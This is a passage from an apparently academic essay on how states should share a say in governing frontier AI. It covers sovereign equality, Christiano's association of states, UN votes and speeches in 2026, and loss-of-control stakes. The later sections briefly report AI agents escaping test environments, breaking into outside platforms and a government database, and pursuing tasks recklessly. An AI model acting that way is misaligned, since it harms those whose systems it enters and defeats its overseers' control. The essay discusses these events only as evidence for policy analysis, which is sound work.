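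Only political equality amounts to equal voice, and international bodies often limit it. The five permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes, and the International Monetary Fund gives its richer members more votes. Viola and colleagues observe that political equality sometimes means only that every state may take part. Functional equality is more firmly established, but it supports a right to withhold consent. If no state may command another, a new rule binds only the states that agree to it. Sovereign equality would let the island state refuse to join a testing treaty, but it would not guarantee the island an equal vote in the treaty's governing body.

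The doctrine's history helps to explain this. The jurists who developed it in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries wanted to protect the independence of the small states that emerged as the Holy Roman Empire fell apart. Thomas Hobbes had described the state as an artificial man, and the jurists reasoned that if states are like people, they must be equal by nature as people are. They left out guilds, leagues of trading cities and the Empire itself, which did not fit the comparison. Hardly any international bodies existed in which states could vote, so nobody had to say how votes should be divided.

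### Christiano's association of states

Thomas Christiano agrees with Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who criticised his argument for equal power, that the argument depends on roughly equal stakes. In Oxford University Press' *Case Study* (2019), a teaching text on global democracy, he considers a world assembly of about 6,500 representatives, one for every million people. Within a country, nearly all of people's basic interests depend on the same government, so their overall stakes in its decisions are about equal, but this is not true across borders. World trade affects only about 10–15% of some economies but nearly 60–70% of others, and equal votes on trade would be unfair to people in the second group. Christiano also worries that some regions would lose vote after vote, and that the world has few parties, unions or news media to help ordinary people monitor the assembly.

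Giving each state one vote is no better. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, objects that it gives people unequal power, because states' populations differ greatly in size. It also lets a majority of states impose laws that don't fit a country's own legal system. Counting people instead of states would solve the first problem but make the second worse. If China and Vietnam decided a treaty by a joint majority of their citizens, China would win whenever its people agreed, since it has about fourteen times as many people. If each country had half of the votes, a Vietnamese citizen's vote would count about fourteen times as much as a Chinese citizen's, and China could also have unsuitable laws imposed on it.

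Christiano would instead let states bind themselves by agreement, provided they represent their people and bargain fairly. In his view, states matter only because they are the one kind of large institution that ordinary people can hold to account, and building others would take a long time. Letting each state consent separately also leaves room for experiments, which are useful when nobody knows how best to reduce poverty or limit climate change.

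A right to refuse would ordinarily let one state ruin an agreement that everyone needs, so Christiano restricts it for "morally mandatory" aims, which states have a duty to pursue together. His list includes peace and security, protection from grave human rights abuses, relief of severe poverty, a decent system of trade and the prevention of environmental catastrophe. Christiano argues in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016) that a state may refuse to join an agreement that serves such an aim only if it has reasons that reasonable people could accept and a workable alternative to offer. A refusal is unacceptable if it contradicts nearly all informed scientists, if it lets the state profit from other states' efforts without contributing, or if it defeats the shared aim by insisting on a separate scheme. Other states may then pressure the refusing state and,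 in some cases, coerce it.

Applied to the testing rule, these limits would rule out some refusals and allow others. Loss of control is not on Christiano's list, although it could come under security. If the home country refused to test its models while relying on other countries to test theirs, it would be taking advantage of them. But it could argue that the danger is small or that inspections would not reduce it, and forecasts of loss of control differ too widely to call that irrational. Christiano also accepts a crushing or severely unfair burden as a reason to refuse. He leaves it to the community of states to judge these excuses. If the states decide by voting, they will again have to settle how to weight the votes.

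### Power and bargaining

Consent means little if a state has no real option to refuse. Christiano therefore wants states to have equal bargaining power, "or at least power in proportion to population and major stakes". These are different standards. The second fits better with his article on trade, which had already rejected equal power for states on the grounds that a larger population has more at stake. It is also close to a person-based weight, which favoured the call-centre country over the island in the earlier example.

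Christiano does not think wealth itself should give a country more power, since a modest gain from trade may decide whether a poor country can afford primary schools. He also distinguishes what a deal could do for people, which he calls their *ex ante* stake, from what it means to them because they are rich or poor. He argues that the *ex ante* stake should determine their power, since otherwise the current distribution of resources alone could give a country more or less say.

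Real bargaining tends to work the other way round. The party that needs an agreement least can most easily walk away, so it can demand the best terms. Christiano's main example is the founding of the World Trade Organization in the 1990s. The older trade system made decisions by consensus, which gave every country a veto. The United States and the European Community wanted new rules on services and intellectual property that many developing countries opposed. The two threatened to leave the old system and start another with those rules. Developing countries could then accept the whole package or lose the gains from more than 40 years of agreements, and they accepted. The United States and the European Community could make this threat because they produced about half of the world's income, though they had far less than half of its people.

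The same could happen in negotiations over a frontier AI treaty. The home country might offer other governments access to its best models only if they agreed to weak tests, and governments that depended on those models would find it hard to refuse. Christiano suggests that poorer states form coalitions, share information and bargain at open conferences, where powerful states may be embarrassed to push too hard. He admits these remedies have had limited success in trade. Coalitions became strong enough to hold up later trade talks, but they won few of the changes they wanted.

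### Lefkowitz, Álvarez and Christiano's replies

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, thinks that Christiano rejects global democracy for the wrong reason. Lefkowitz would first ask whether people in different countries need a common rule, and only then how to divide votes on it. If they can treat one another justly by keeping their activities from damaging each other's basic interests, a common rule is optional, any state may decline it, and unequal stakes are a secondary matter.

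By this standard, whether states have a duty to submit to a rule on AI depends largely on whether a country can keep the effects of its AI at home. Lefkowitz accepts that states have a duty to submit to rules against aggressive war and rules assigning responsibility for cross-border pollution. A rule against releasing dangerous models resembles these, because no country could keep an uncontrolled system inside its borders. A rule protecting call-centre jobs would be harder to defend this way, since a country can refuse to buy a service from another without wronging it.

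Lefkowitz also doubts that stakes differ where common rules are a duty. The philosopher Laura Valentini argued that people in Bangladesh have a greater stake in climate decisions than people in Britain, and that disabled people have a greater stake in laws on access to public places. Lefkowitz replies that in the long run both countries have an equal interest in limiting warming, even if they would choose different limits, and that everyone has an equal interest in access to public places. But this reply concerns how important the subject is to people, whereas a stake is the difference that a particular decision would make to them. A wheelchair user may be unable to enter a library that has no ramp, while other people can enter with or without one. She therefore has a larger stake in a law on ramps, even if they all value the library equally.

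Christiano replies that states already form a loose political system, because they share aims that none can achieve alone and disagree about how to pursue them. They therefore need a way to decide together. But he thinks equal votes in a central body would be wrong because states' stakes differ so greatly. His reply answers Lefkowitz where cooperation is a duty, but it does not show that every AI rule concerns a case of that kind.

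They also disagree about what free agreements would produce. Lefkowitz expects states with more at stake to have more say if they bargain under free and fair conditions. The founding of the World Trade Organization suggests that actual conditions are far from free and fair. The island state would have every reason to put time and effort into a testing treaty, as Christiano once suggested such states would, but that effort would not give it anything to withhold when bargaining with other states.

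Álvarez (2016), in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, identifies a weakness in consent even among good democracies. Parliaments usually have to approve treaties, and their members answer to voters at home, so even a generous leader can concede little to foreigners. Álvarez proposes adding an international chamber whose members do not represent nations. Christiano accepts that rich democracies have often failed poorer countries but denies that this is inevitable. Some citizens protested against the Vietnam War out of concern for people abroad, and a few countries give more in aid than the target of 0.7% of GDP, although most give less. Both observations are fair, but aid on that scale is little evidence that the home country's voters would accept large losses to protect the island.

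### Power without votes

Some democratic theorists want to keep the all-affected principle but think it is a mistake to search for the right voting body. They call themselves realists because they start from the institutions that already have power over people, including governments, companies, campaign groups and markets. They argue that the people these institutions affect should gain power within them, and that voting is only one way to get it. Those people may also need money, physical safety, freedom to organise, and access to courts or complaint procedures in other countries.

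Disputes over land for palm oil show how this could work. Villagers may have to deal with a plantation company, two levels of government, a World Bank ombudsman and an industry roundtable. The company is closest to the harm, but a seat on its consultation panel may achieve nothing if the company cannot or will not meet the villagers' demands. They might do better with a seat on a body that can impose a standard and whose other members share some of their interests. On this account, people have the strongest claim to a seat on the bodies where it would give them real power.

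Under the same advice, call-centre workers and the island's government would seek influence in different institutions. The workers might gain more from a role in setting the terms on which large firms buy AI services than from their country's vote in a UN forum. The island would need access to whoever can stop a dangerous release. This approach is more practical than a world assembly, but it gives up some political equality, and it can strengthen unjust institutions by making them look more legitimate. Realists concede both points, since they want institutions that deserve support now and treat justice as a separate question. The second problem could be serious for frontier AI, because the most powerful institutions are the developers and their home government, and other countries would depend on them for access.

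### From persons to states

Arguments about equal status do not easily apply to states. A state has no self-respect to lose, and any harm from ranking below another state falls on its people. Equal votes for states can even make people less equal. If the island and the call-centre country each have one vote, an islander's share of a vote is 1,000 times that of a person in the call-centre country. A relational egalitarian who objected to giving one neighbour a second vote would have to take this inequality seriously too.

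An equal vote would not necessarily make the islanders anybody's superiors, because votes are only part of a country's influence. Large countries usually also have bigger markets, stronger armies and more experts to send to negotiations. Bengtson and Nielsen count informal influence as part of having a say, and if the same holds for countries, an equal vote might only bring the island closer to having enough. This is a good reason to give small states more votes than their share of the world's population, but it does not show that votes should be exactly equal. Weights that grew with the square root of population, for example, would give the larger country about 32 times the island's votes instead of 1,000 times.

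The comparison between states and persons is weakest where a government does not represent its people. Christiano requires the states in his association to be highly representative, but he mentions this condition only briefly before setting it aside. A dictator who casts a country's vote has the arbitrary power that Ingham wants to equalize. Excluding such governments would not give their people a voice either, and it might leave some countries that build or host powerful AI outside the treaty.

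Neither equal nor proportional voice solves the problem of governments that don't represent their people. Weighting votes by population and stakes gives a dictator more votes the more people he rules, even though he doesn't represent them. One vote per state limits each dictator to a single vote, but it gives a dozen small dictatorships twelve times the votes of the largest democracy. Which system gives unrepresentative governments more power depends on whether they rule mainly large countries or small ones.

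## The United Nations votes and speeches of 2026 on AI governance

The UN General Assembly already gives its 193 members an equal voice, with one vote each regardless of population, form of government or stake in the matter. During 2025 and 2026, members used those votes to create two bodies on AI and appoint the experts on one of them, and then split over a Russian draft on the UN's role. All three decisions left out military AI.

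### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Both bodies originated in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN group of experts and law-makers. According to *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, an article from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, they are meant to make international AI governance much more inclusive. Their rules are in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

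The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Their annual report summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It has to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so they can describe the dangers of releasing untested models but should not tell governments to require tests.

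The selection criteria for the Panel are expertise, a balance of regions and genders, and representation of countries at varying levels of technological development. No more than two of the 40 members may share a nationality, so one country can hold at most 5% of the seats, although India and China each have about 17% of the world's people. At least 153 UN member states have no citizen on the Panel. Exposure to harm is not among the criteria, so a country that expects to lose millions of jobs has no better claim to a seat than one that expects to lose few.

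The Assembly appointed the Panel's first 40 members in February 2026. The United States demanded a recorded vote and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports a vote of 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Another 72 members did not vote. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest. The country with the most to gain or lose commercially thus had one of the 119 votes cast for or against, and the Panel went ahead.

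The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, attended by governments, companies, academics and campaign groups. They may discuss safety, human rights, open-source models and the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries, among other subjects, but they take no votes. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The Panel has a similar pair of co-chairs. This arrangement gives developed and developing countries equal standing as groups rather than as individual states.

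An earlier draft of the resolution would have let the Dialogue lead to a declaration, negotiated by governments, on priorities for AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. In the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue only consult governments on "common understandings", which then feed into a review of the UN's digital policy. Members who want to adopt a text without a vote have to satisfy anyone who might demand one, which tends to favour weaker wording. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said after the adoption that it had shown considerable flexibility in the talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It still wanted developing countries to have a full part in shaping the rules.

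The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, every country could take part for the first time, but some did not attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, gives nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. Travel costs may explain some of the absences, since the founding resolution only encourages donors to help delegates from developing countries attend.

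The participants agreed on little. EJIL: Talk! compares their written statements and finds that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, whereas the statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The most promising common theme was access to the technology. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes a tension that affects any such forum. The Dialogue gets its legitimacy from including all countries on formally equal terms, but having them all there makes substantive agreement harder.

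### What governments asked for in September 2026

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements at the Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from only five statements four years earlier. The Security Council also met on 23 September to discuss the risks of frontier AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Many of the speakers wanted a greater say, but they differed on what a fair say would be.

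Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came closest to the all-affected principle. She said that AI would affect every state, so every state should have had the opportunity to shape the rules. This is an argument for including every state, but it doesn't settle how much weight each should have. An "opportunity to shape" the rules could mean an equal vote or a serious hearing before others decide.

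The Democratic Republic of Congo asked for something more like a sufficient voice. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not just receive standards they had not adequately helped to write, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A country could adequately help to write standards without having an equal share in writing them.

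The country's prime minister also linked AI to cobalt and other minerals. So did South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, who said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules". By a stake, Lamola meant a part in the decision, not the amount that Africa could gain or lose from it. The mention of minerals suggests a different ground for influence, which is that the AI industry needs what these countries supply. That could give them bargaining power that the island state in the earlier examples lacks. It could also give them a stake in the proportional sense, since a rule that slowed the building of data centres might reduce demand for their exports, though they would then have a reason to vote against the rule.

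Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow down frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would control everyone else's access to the technology. His concern resembles the relational argument for equal voice, because someone can object to living under the gatekeepers' decisions even if the slowdown would make people safer.

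India, Argentina and Nigeria seemed to care more about freedom from common rules than about a say in them. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and strategies, an appeal to functional equality. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to giving some people the power to limit what everyone else can create, and promised not to regulate in advance. That objection applies to a common rule however the votes are divided. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia" and spoke of what AI could do for health care, schools and farming.

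Nigeria's position matters for proportional voice because a country's stake includes the benefits it could miss as well as the harms it could suffer. If slowing AI would deprive Nigerians of better clinics and harvests, Nigeria could be entitled to a larger vote, which it might use to oppose a slowdown. Giving developing countries more votes would therefore not necessarily lead to stricter rules. Barbados, Pakistan and Nigeria may all be more vulnerable than the countries that build frontier models, but they would not necessarily vote the same way.

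The clearest call for equal voice came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who compared AI with climate change and said that developing nations should have an equal voice in dealing with both. The same comparison could have led him to proportional voice if he had followed Valentini's view of Bangladesh and Britain. It is also unclear what would be equal. If every state had one vote, developing countries would hold a large majority, as they do in the Assembly. If developing countries as a group had the same weight as developed countries as a group, they would hold half of the votes, more than in the G7 but less than in the Assembly.

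In Jahangir and Hendrix's account, none of the eleven governments asked for more voice than other states on the grounds that AI would affect it more. Neither did Wagner in the remarks Reuters reported. Since 128 delegations mentioned AI, one of the others may well have asked for this, but it was clearly not a common demand. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, did ask who bears the risks of AI, the question such a demand would start from.

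This silence makes tactical sense. Most of these countries have no vote in the G7 or the OECD and no say in US or Chinese law, so an equal say would be a large gain. If a government argued that it deserved more say because it had more at stake, the United States could make the same argument, citing its companies' revenue, its investors' savings and its security. Small states also have far more votes per person in the Assembly than large states, and they could lose this advantage if members began to discuss who deserves how many votes.

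### The vote in the Second Committee

All 193 members of the General Assembly belong to its Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. In late November 2026 the committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but the first reports appeared in Moscow when it was still the evening of the 24th in New York. One of these, Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), gives 42 abstentions, though the UN's figure seems safer.

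Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia. Its 13 paragraphs would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI for development, and address support for the Panel and the Dialogue. One clause calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Aleshin, 2026), a report for Russian state television, describes the sponsors' main concern as widening developing countries' access to the technology and preventing a monopoly by a few states or companies. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations.

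Much of this resembles what Barbados, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had said in September, and few of the objections to the draft addressed it directly. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections. The United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay also voted against the draft. Russia denied that it would duplicate existing work, and Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making the technology and its rules.

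Mexico voted in favour but wanted members to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that developing countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. This is a complaint about sufficient voice, because Zambia has the same vote as Germany, but a vote is of limited use if a government cannot afford to send people who understand the subject.

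The division was unusually deep for this committee. According to UN General Assembly records, the committee's text on information technology for development passed by 174 to 2 a year earlier, with one abstention. On the day of the AI vote, a text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 to 3. Only 41% of the UN's members voted for the AI draft, which passed because abstentions don't count under the Assembly's rules. If the 47 abstaining states had voted no, it would have failed by 104 to 79. It would also have failed under the two-thirds rule that the Assembly reserves for important questions such as peace and security, because it won only 58% of the 136 votes for and against.

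The committee's approval is not final. Kommersant reports that the full Assembly will take up the draft in December 2026. The same states have the same votes there, so the draft will probably pass unless many that abstained oppose it.

A count by population would need the full list of votes, which neither EconoTimes nor Kommersant gives, but a partial estimate is possible. If all 27 EU members voted as Ireland did, the opponents that EconoTimes names or implies come to 36 of the 57. Those 36 have about 1.1 billion people, or roughly 13% of the world's population. India and China have about 1.4 billion each, so a yes from either would outweigh all 36. If votes were weighted by population, the result would depend largely on two governments whose votes made up about 1% of the total in the committee.

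The votes also did not follow how worried governments were about AI. Norway voted no, though it had just launched an appeal with Finland for control of frontier models. Australia's prime minister had disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation notes, but Australia still joined Canada's objections. A country can want strict rules on AI and still dislike a particular text, its sponsor or its timing. Most states probably had only a small stake in this draft, because it would have changed so little.

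### Equal votes on a text that binds nobody

The states where developers build frontier models can ignore the Assembly's recommendations. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told the Security Council that talks between governments must not become a way of governing AI globally. China took the opposite position. The United States and China still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which shows that they will accept some limits, but no other state had a vote on it.

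A rough calculation shows how little the division of votes matters here. If all 193 members voted by tossing a coin, any one of them would decide the result about 6% of the time, because that is how often the other 192 would split evenly. If the developers' home country changed its policy in response to 2% of resolutions, the island state's vote would change that policy about 0.12% of the time, and a second vote would raise this to 0.23%. If the island had only one vote but the home country followed 20% of resolutions, the figure would be 1.15%. These numbers are invented, but unless compliance is already high, small states should care more about whether the home country follows resolutions than about their share of the votes.

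The influence of a non-binding text depends on how many states support it, and especially on which ones, so a bare majority counts for much less than it would in a parliament. Equal votes let the 79 supporters of the Russian draft outvote its 57 opponents, but could not make them take the text seriously. The opponents included the United States and most of its allies, who can now reply, as the United Kingdom did, that there was no consensus.

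Recommendations sometimes become law. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and by 1966 governments had turned much of it into two treaties. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called in September for a UN convention on AI, which could follow the same path. But the United States has never ratified one of the two human rights treaties, so that treaty does not bind it. The process also took 18 years, which would be a very long wait for a rule on frontier AI.

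Equal votes have achieved more where the Assembly does not need anyone to comply. It did not need the United States' permission to appoint the Panel, and by September the Panel had published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into another company's platform. Every government, including the island state's, can read the account and use it to ask the developers better questions. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide consultations before the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

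This gives states a real but limited voice. The Panel summarises existing research, so it depends on what developers and outside testers choose to publish, and no majority in the Assembly can order a company to open its models to inspection. The Assembly also cannot prevent the gatekeeping that Pakistan fears. If the United States and China, or the leading companies, agreed to slow down and to restrict access to their best models, the other states could pass a resolution against it, with one vote each, but could not overturn the agreement.

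## Loss of control: a harm to which nearly every state is exposed

If the United States and China agreed on how fast to develop frontier AI, they would also set the level of danger for every other country. This is clearest with loss of control, because a system that nobody could stop would not stay in the country that built it. Loss of control therefore gives other states a stronger claim to a say in the decision than job losses do, and at first sight it gives them all an equal claim.

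### The evidence in late 2026

One of the most recent official warnings came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its directors briefed the prime minister on the risk at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the letter, which The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes, they said they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". They thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, had come a lot closer in recent months. They also saw significant limitations in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that these would be adequate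 for much more capable systems.

Events earlier in the year had made such warnings more concrete. Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that some of their models had entered real outside systems during tests, and the UN's Scientific Panel described similar behaviour by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. People could still shut the models down, so none of these cases was a full loss of control. They show that the barriers around a test can fail, but they are weak evidence of how likely a much larger failure is.

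A warning that loss of control "could" happen may be enough to justify caution, but weighting votes by each state's stake in the testing rule requires estimating how likely the harm is with the rule and without it. Nobody has estimates of either probability that most governments would accept.

### From universal exposure to equal votes

Suppose that a loss of control would kill everyone. Let L be what each person would lose, and suppose the testing rule would lower the probability of the catastrophe from p to q. Leaving aside any other effects of the rule, each person's stake in it is

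stake = (p − q) × L

The difference p − q is the same for everyone, because there is only one catastrophe to avoid. If L is the same too, all stakes are equal, and proportional voice itself requires equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in national elections for this reason. Applied to loss of control, their reasoning would cover more than 8 billion people instead of the citizens of one country.

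The argument is attractive because supporters of equal and proportional voice could both accept it. But it implies equal stakes for people rather than for states, so a state's total stake is proportional to its population. If votes were weighted by these stakes, India would have about 17% of them instead of the 0.5% it has in the General Assembly, while the island state, with its 100,000 people, would have about 0.001%.

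A state-based weight would give each state one vote, since all the average stakes are equal. But this result comes from the averaging and fits poorly with the premise. An islander and a person in the call-centre country stand to lose the same thing, yet the islander's share of a vote would be 1,000 times as large. The fact that everyone might die therefore doesn't justify one state, one vote, though small states can still defend it on other grounds, such as sovereign equality or their weakness in bargaining.

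The assumption that L is the same for everyone also needs a defence, because people who have more would lose more if they lost everything. In the earlier table, the island state had an interest level of 16 and the developers' home country had 100. If a catastrophe reduced both to zero, their stakes would be 16 and 100. Taking square roots gives 4 and 10, which narrows the gap, but no function that rises with wellbeing could close it.

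Stakes are equal only if every life counts the same, however well it is going. Most people would probably accept this about death, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey's focus on flourishing instead of money already makes the gap between rich and poor countries smaller. Still, people must add this premise about human equality to the formula themselves. Measuring the loss in remaining years of life would instead give larger stakes to countries where most people are young.

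### Smaller catastrophes and weaker rules

Not every loss of control would kill everyone. AI systems might disrupt banks, hospitals and power grids for months before people managed to isolate the AI. Countries that run these services through connected software would suffer badly, while a remote island with little such software might lose little.

To see how this affects the argument, suppose a total catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm to each person. A lesser one would do 100 units to each person in a highly connected country and 10 to each islander. Without the testing rule, the lesser catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening. The rule would halve the chance of each catastrophe. The table uses these invented numbers to show each person's stake under three forecasts of the chance of total catastrophe.

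| Chance of total catastrophe without the rule | Stake in the connected country | Stake on the island | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 + 10 = 60 | 50 + 1 = 51 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 7 |

If the chance of a total catastrophe is 10%, that shared danger outweighs the lesser catastrophe, and people's stakes are nearly equal. If it is 0.1%, the lesser catastrophe matters more, and a person in the connected country has seven times the islander's stake. Universal exposure therefore supports equal votes per person only for those who think a total catastrophe is fairly likely. Governments disagree widely about the danger. President Trump has called concerns about AI risks a "hoax", according to Dunya News, while Burnham has called the present moment a dangerous tipping point. The two would disagree about whether people's stakes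 are equal before they discussed votes.

People's stakes in a rule depend as much on the rule's strength as on the size of the danger. If a weak rule lowered the chance of total catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, it would be worth only 0.1 units to each person in the world. If it also cost each person in the developers' home country 5 units in lost income, their stake would be 4.9 units, or 49 times everyone else's, and nearly all of it would count against the rule. Exact proportionality would then give the most votes per person to those who profit from the danger, which seems perverse for a rule about human survival. But the rest of the world would not lose much if such a weak rule failed.

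Whether the testing rule is weak in this sense is partly a technical question. The British institute's doubts about safety techniques suggest that inspectors may find a fault no one knows how to repair. In that case, the tests would reduce the danger only if a failed test blocked the model's release. If developers could publish the results and release the model anyway, everyone outside the industry would have much less at stake in the rule.

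### The cost of waiting

Testing a new model delays its benefits to the people who could use it. Dunya News reports two estimates of how much developing countries might gain from AI. The World Bank has said AI could let them achieve a century's worth of development within a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions.

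These figures imply very different losses from a delay. If the Fund's 4% built up evenly over ten years, a one-year delay would reduce output by about 0.4% in each of those years, or about two weeks' output in all. On the World Bank's figure, a country that had to wait a year would make one ordinary year's progress instead of ten, leaving it nine years behind where it could have been. Nigeria's impatience with warnings about AI makes good sense if the World Bank is right, but less sense if the Fund is.

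A testing rule would probably cost an amount closer to the lower figure, or less. A clinic without reliable electricity gains little from an earlier release, and the rule would not slow the building of power lines. It would delay only new frontier models, so schools and farmers could keep using older ones. Neither institution estimated the effect of such a rule, though, and a long delay would cost more than a short one. Even a small loss of income matters more to people who have little, so poorer countries could have more at stake in a delay than their share of the world economy suggests.

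Delay also affects how benefits are shared, which was Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping. If the testing rule let developers use their newest models internally while everyone else waited, the gap between countries would grow during every test. The opening example avoided one form of this problem by applying the rule to armies as well as companies. A government that wanted to reduce what poorer countries stand to lose from delay could also require access on fair terms once a model had passed.

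Developer states face different burdens. Their companies would pay for inspections and earn revenue later, and their governments would fear losing ground to rivals. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top economic and security priority. A rule could end the American lead if it bound only American developers, but would change it very little if it delayed Chinese developers equally.

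The home country's stake therefore depends on which other states have to comply. This makes proportional voice difficult to apply, because negotiators could not calculate the home country's votes until they knew which states the treaty would bind, but they would need those votes to decide the terms. They could calculate a separate set of weights for each version of the treaty, as the theorem on weighted majorities requires. Every government would then have a reason to dispute the forecasts for each version, which could delay the treaty.

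### People not yet born

A lasting loss of control would also affect future generations, who have no vote and may greatly outnumber everyone alive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey include them through the principle that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes, which they regard as more basic than proportional power. People who can speak for themselves should do so, and trustees should hold the shares of the rest.

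Brighouse and Fleurbaey favour making the whole electorate the trustee for future generations. They argue that the only people without a direct genetic interest in the future are those who have no children and can no longer have any. They add that designing institutions on the assumption that these people also lack a moral interest in the future would be insulting, and might make the assumption come true.

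Spreading the future's share over all living people would make their votes more equal. In the earlier example, each islander had a stake of 50 and each person in the call-centre country had a stake of 2, a ratio of 25. If future people's stakes added 500 units for every living person, the weights would be 550 and 502, and the islander's vote would count only about 1.1 times as much. If the future matters a great deal, trusteeship therefore gives people nearly equal votes, and so weights states roughly by population, even when the living have very unequal stakes.

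Governments might prefer to represent their own future citizens, which would shift votes towards countries with growing populations, many of them in Africa, and away from China and much of Europe. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's discussion of parents counts against this on some issues. They think parents are well placed to judge a child's short-term interests but have no special insight into the child's long-term political interests, so parents should not generally get extra votes in politics. They also allow a person to have different trustees for different kinds of decision. By the same reasoning, Nigeria's government may be the best trustee for future Nigerians on how AI could improve clinics and farming. But it has no better claim than other governments to represent them on whether humanity keeps control of AI, because that interest is the same everywhere.

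Weights by population already involve a trustee of this kind, because they count children and give their votes to the government of the country where they live. Nearly half of Niger's people are under 15, compared with about one in nine in Japan, so Niger would have a smaller share of the votes if only adults counted. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the whole electorate should represent children on the main political questions, which would favour counting only adults when the issue is loss of control.

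The trustee argument has two further problems. A trustee casts future people's votes along with their own, and the two sets of interests may conflict. Someone born in 2100 will hardly notice whether a medicine arrived in 2028 or 2029, but will care a great deal whether people lost control of AI before then. Future people would therefore mostly want the testing rule if it worked. Suppose a person in the home country would lose 5 units under the rule and also holds 500 units in trust for future people who favour it. A conscientious trustee would vote for the rule. A selfish one would cast all 505 votes against it, so the votes held for future people would strengthen the opposition. A separate office could cast those votes instead, but states would have to agree on who should run it.

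The other problem is whether to count people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. The formula for a stake requires a person's level of wellbeing under both options, but someone who would have been born in 2100 has no level of wellbeing under the option in which everyone dies before then. Treating the missing level as zero gives future people an immense combined stake. Leaving such people out has the odd result that extinction affects fewer future people than a loss of control that humanity survives. Philosophers have not settled this question, and states would have to take a position on it, at least implicitly, before they could quantify the future's share.

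### Finland, Norway and Britain

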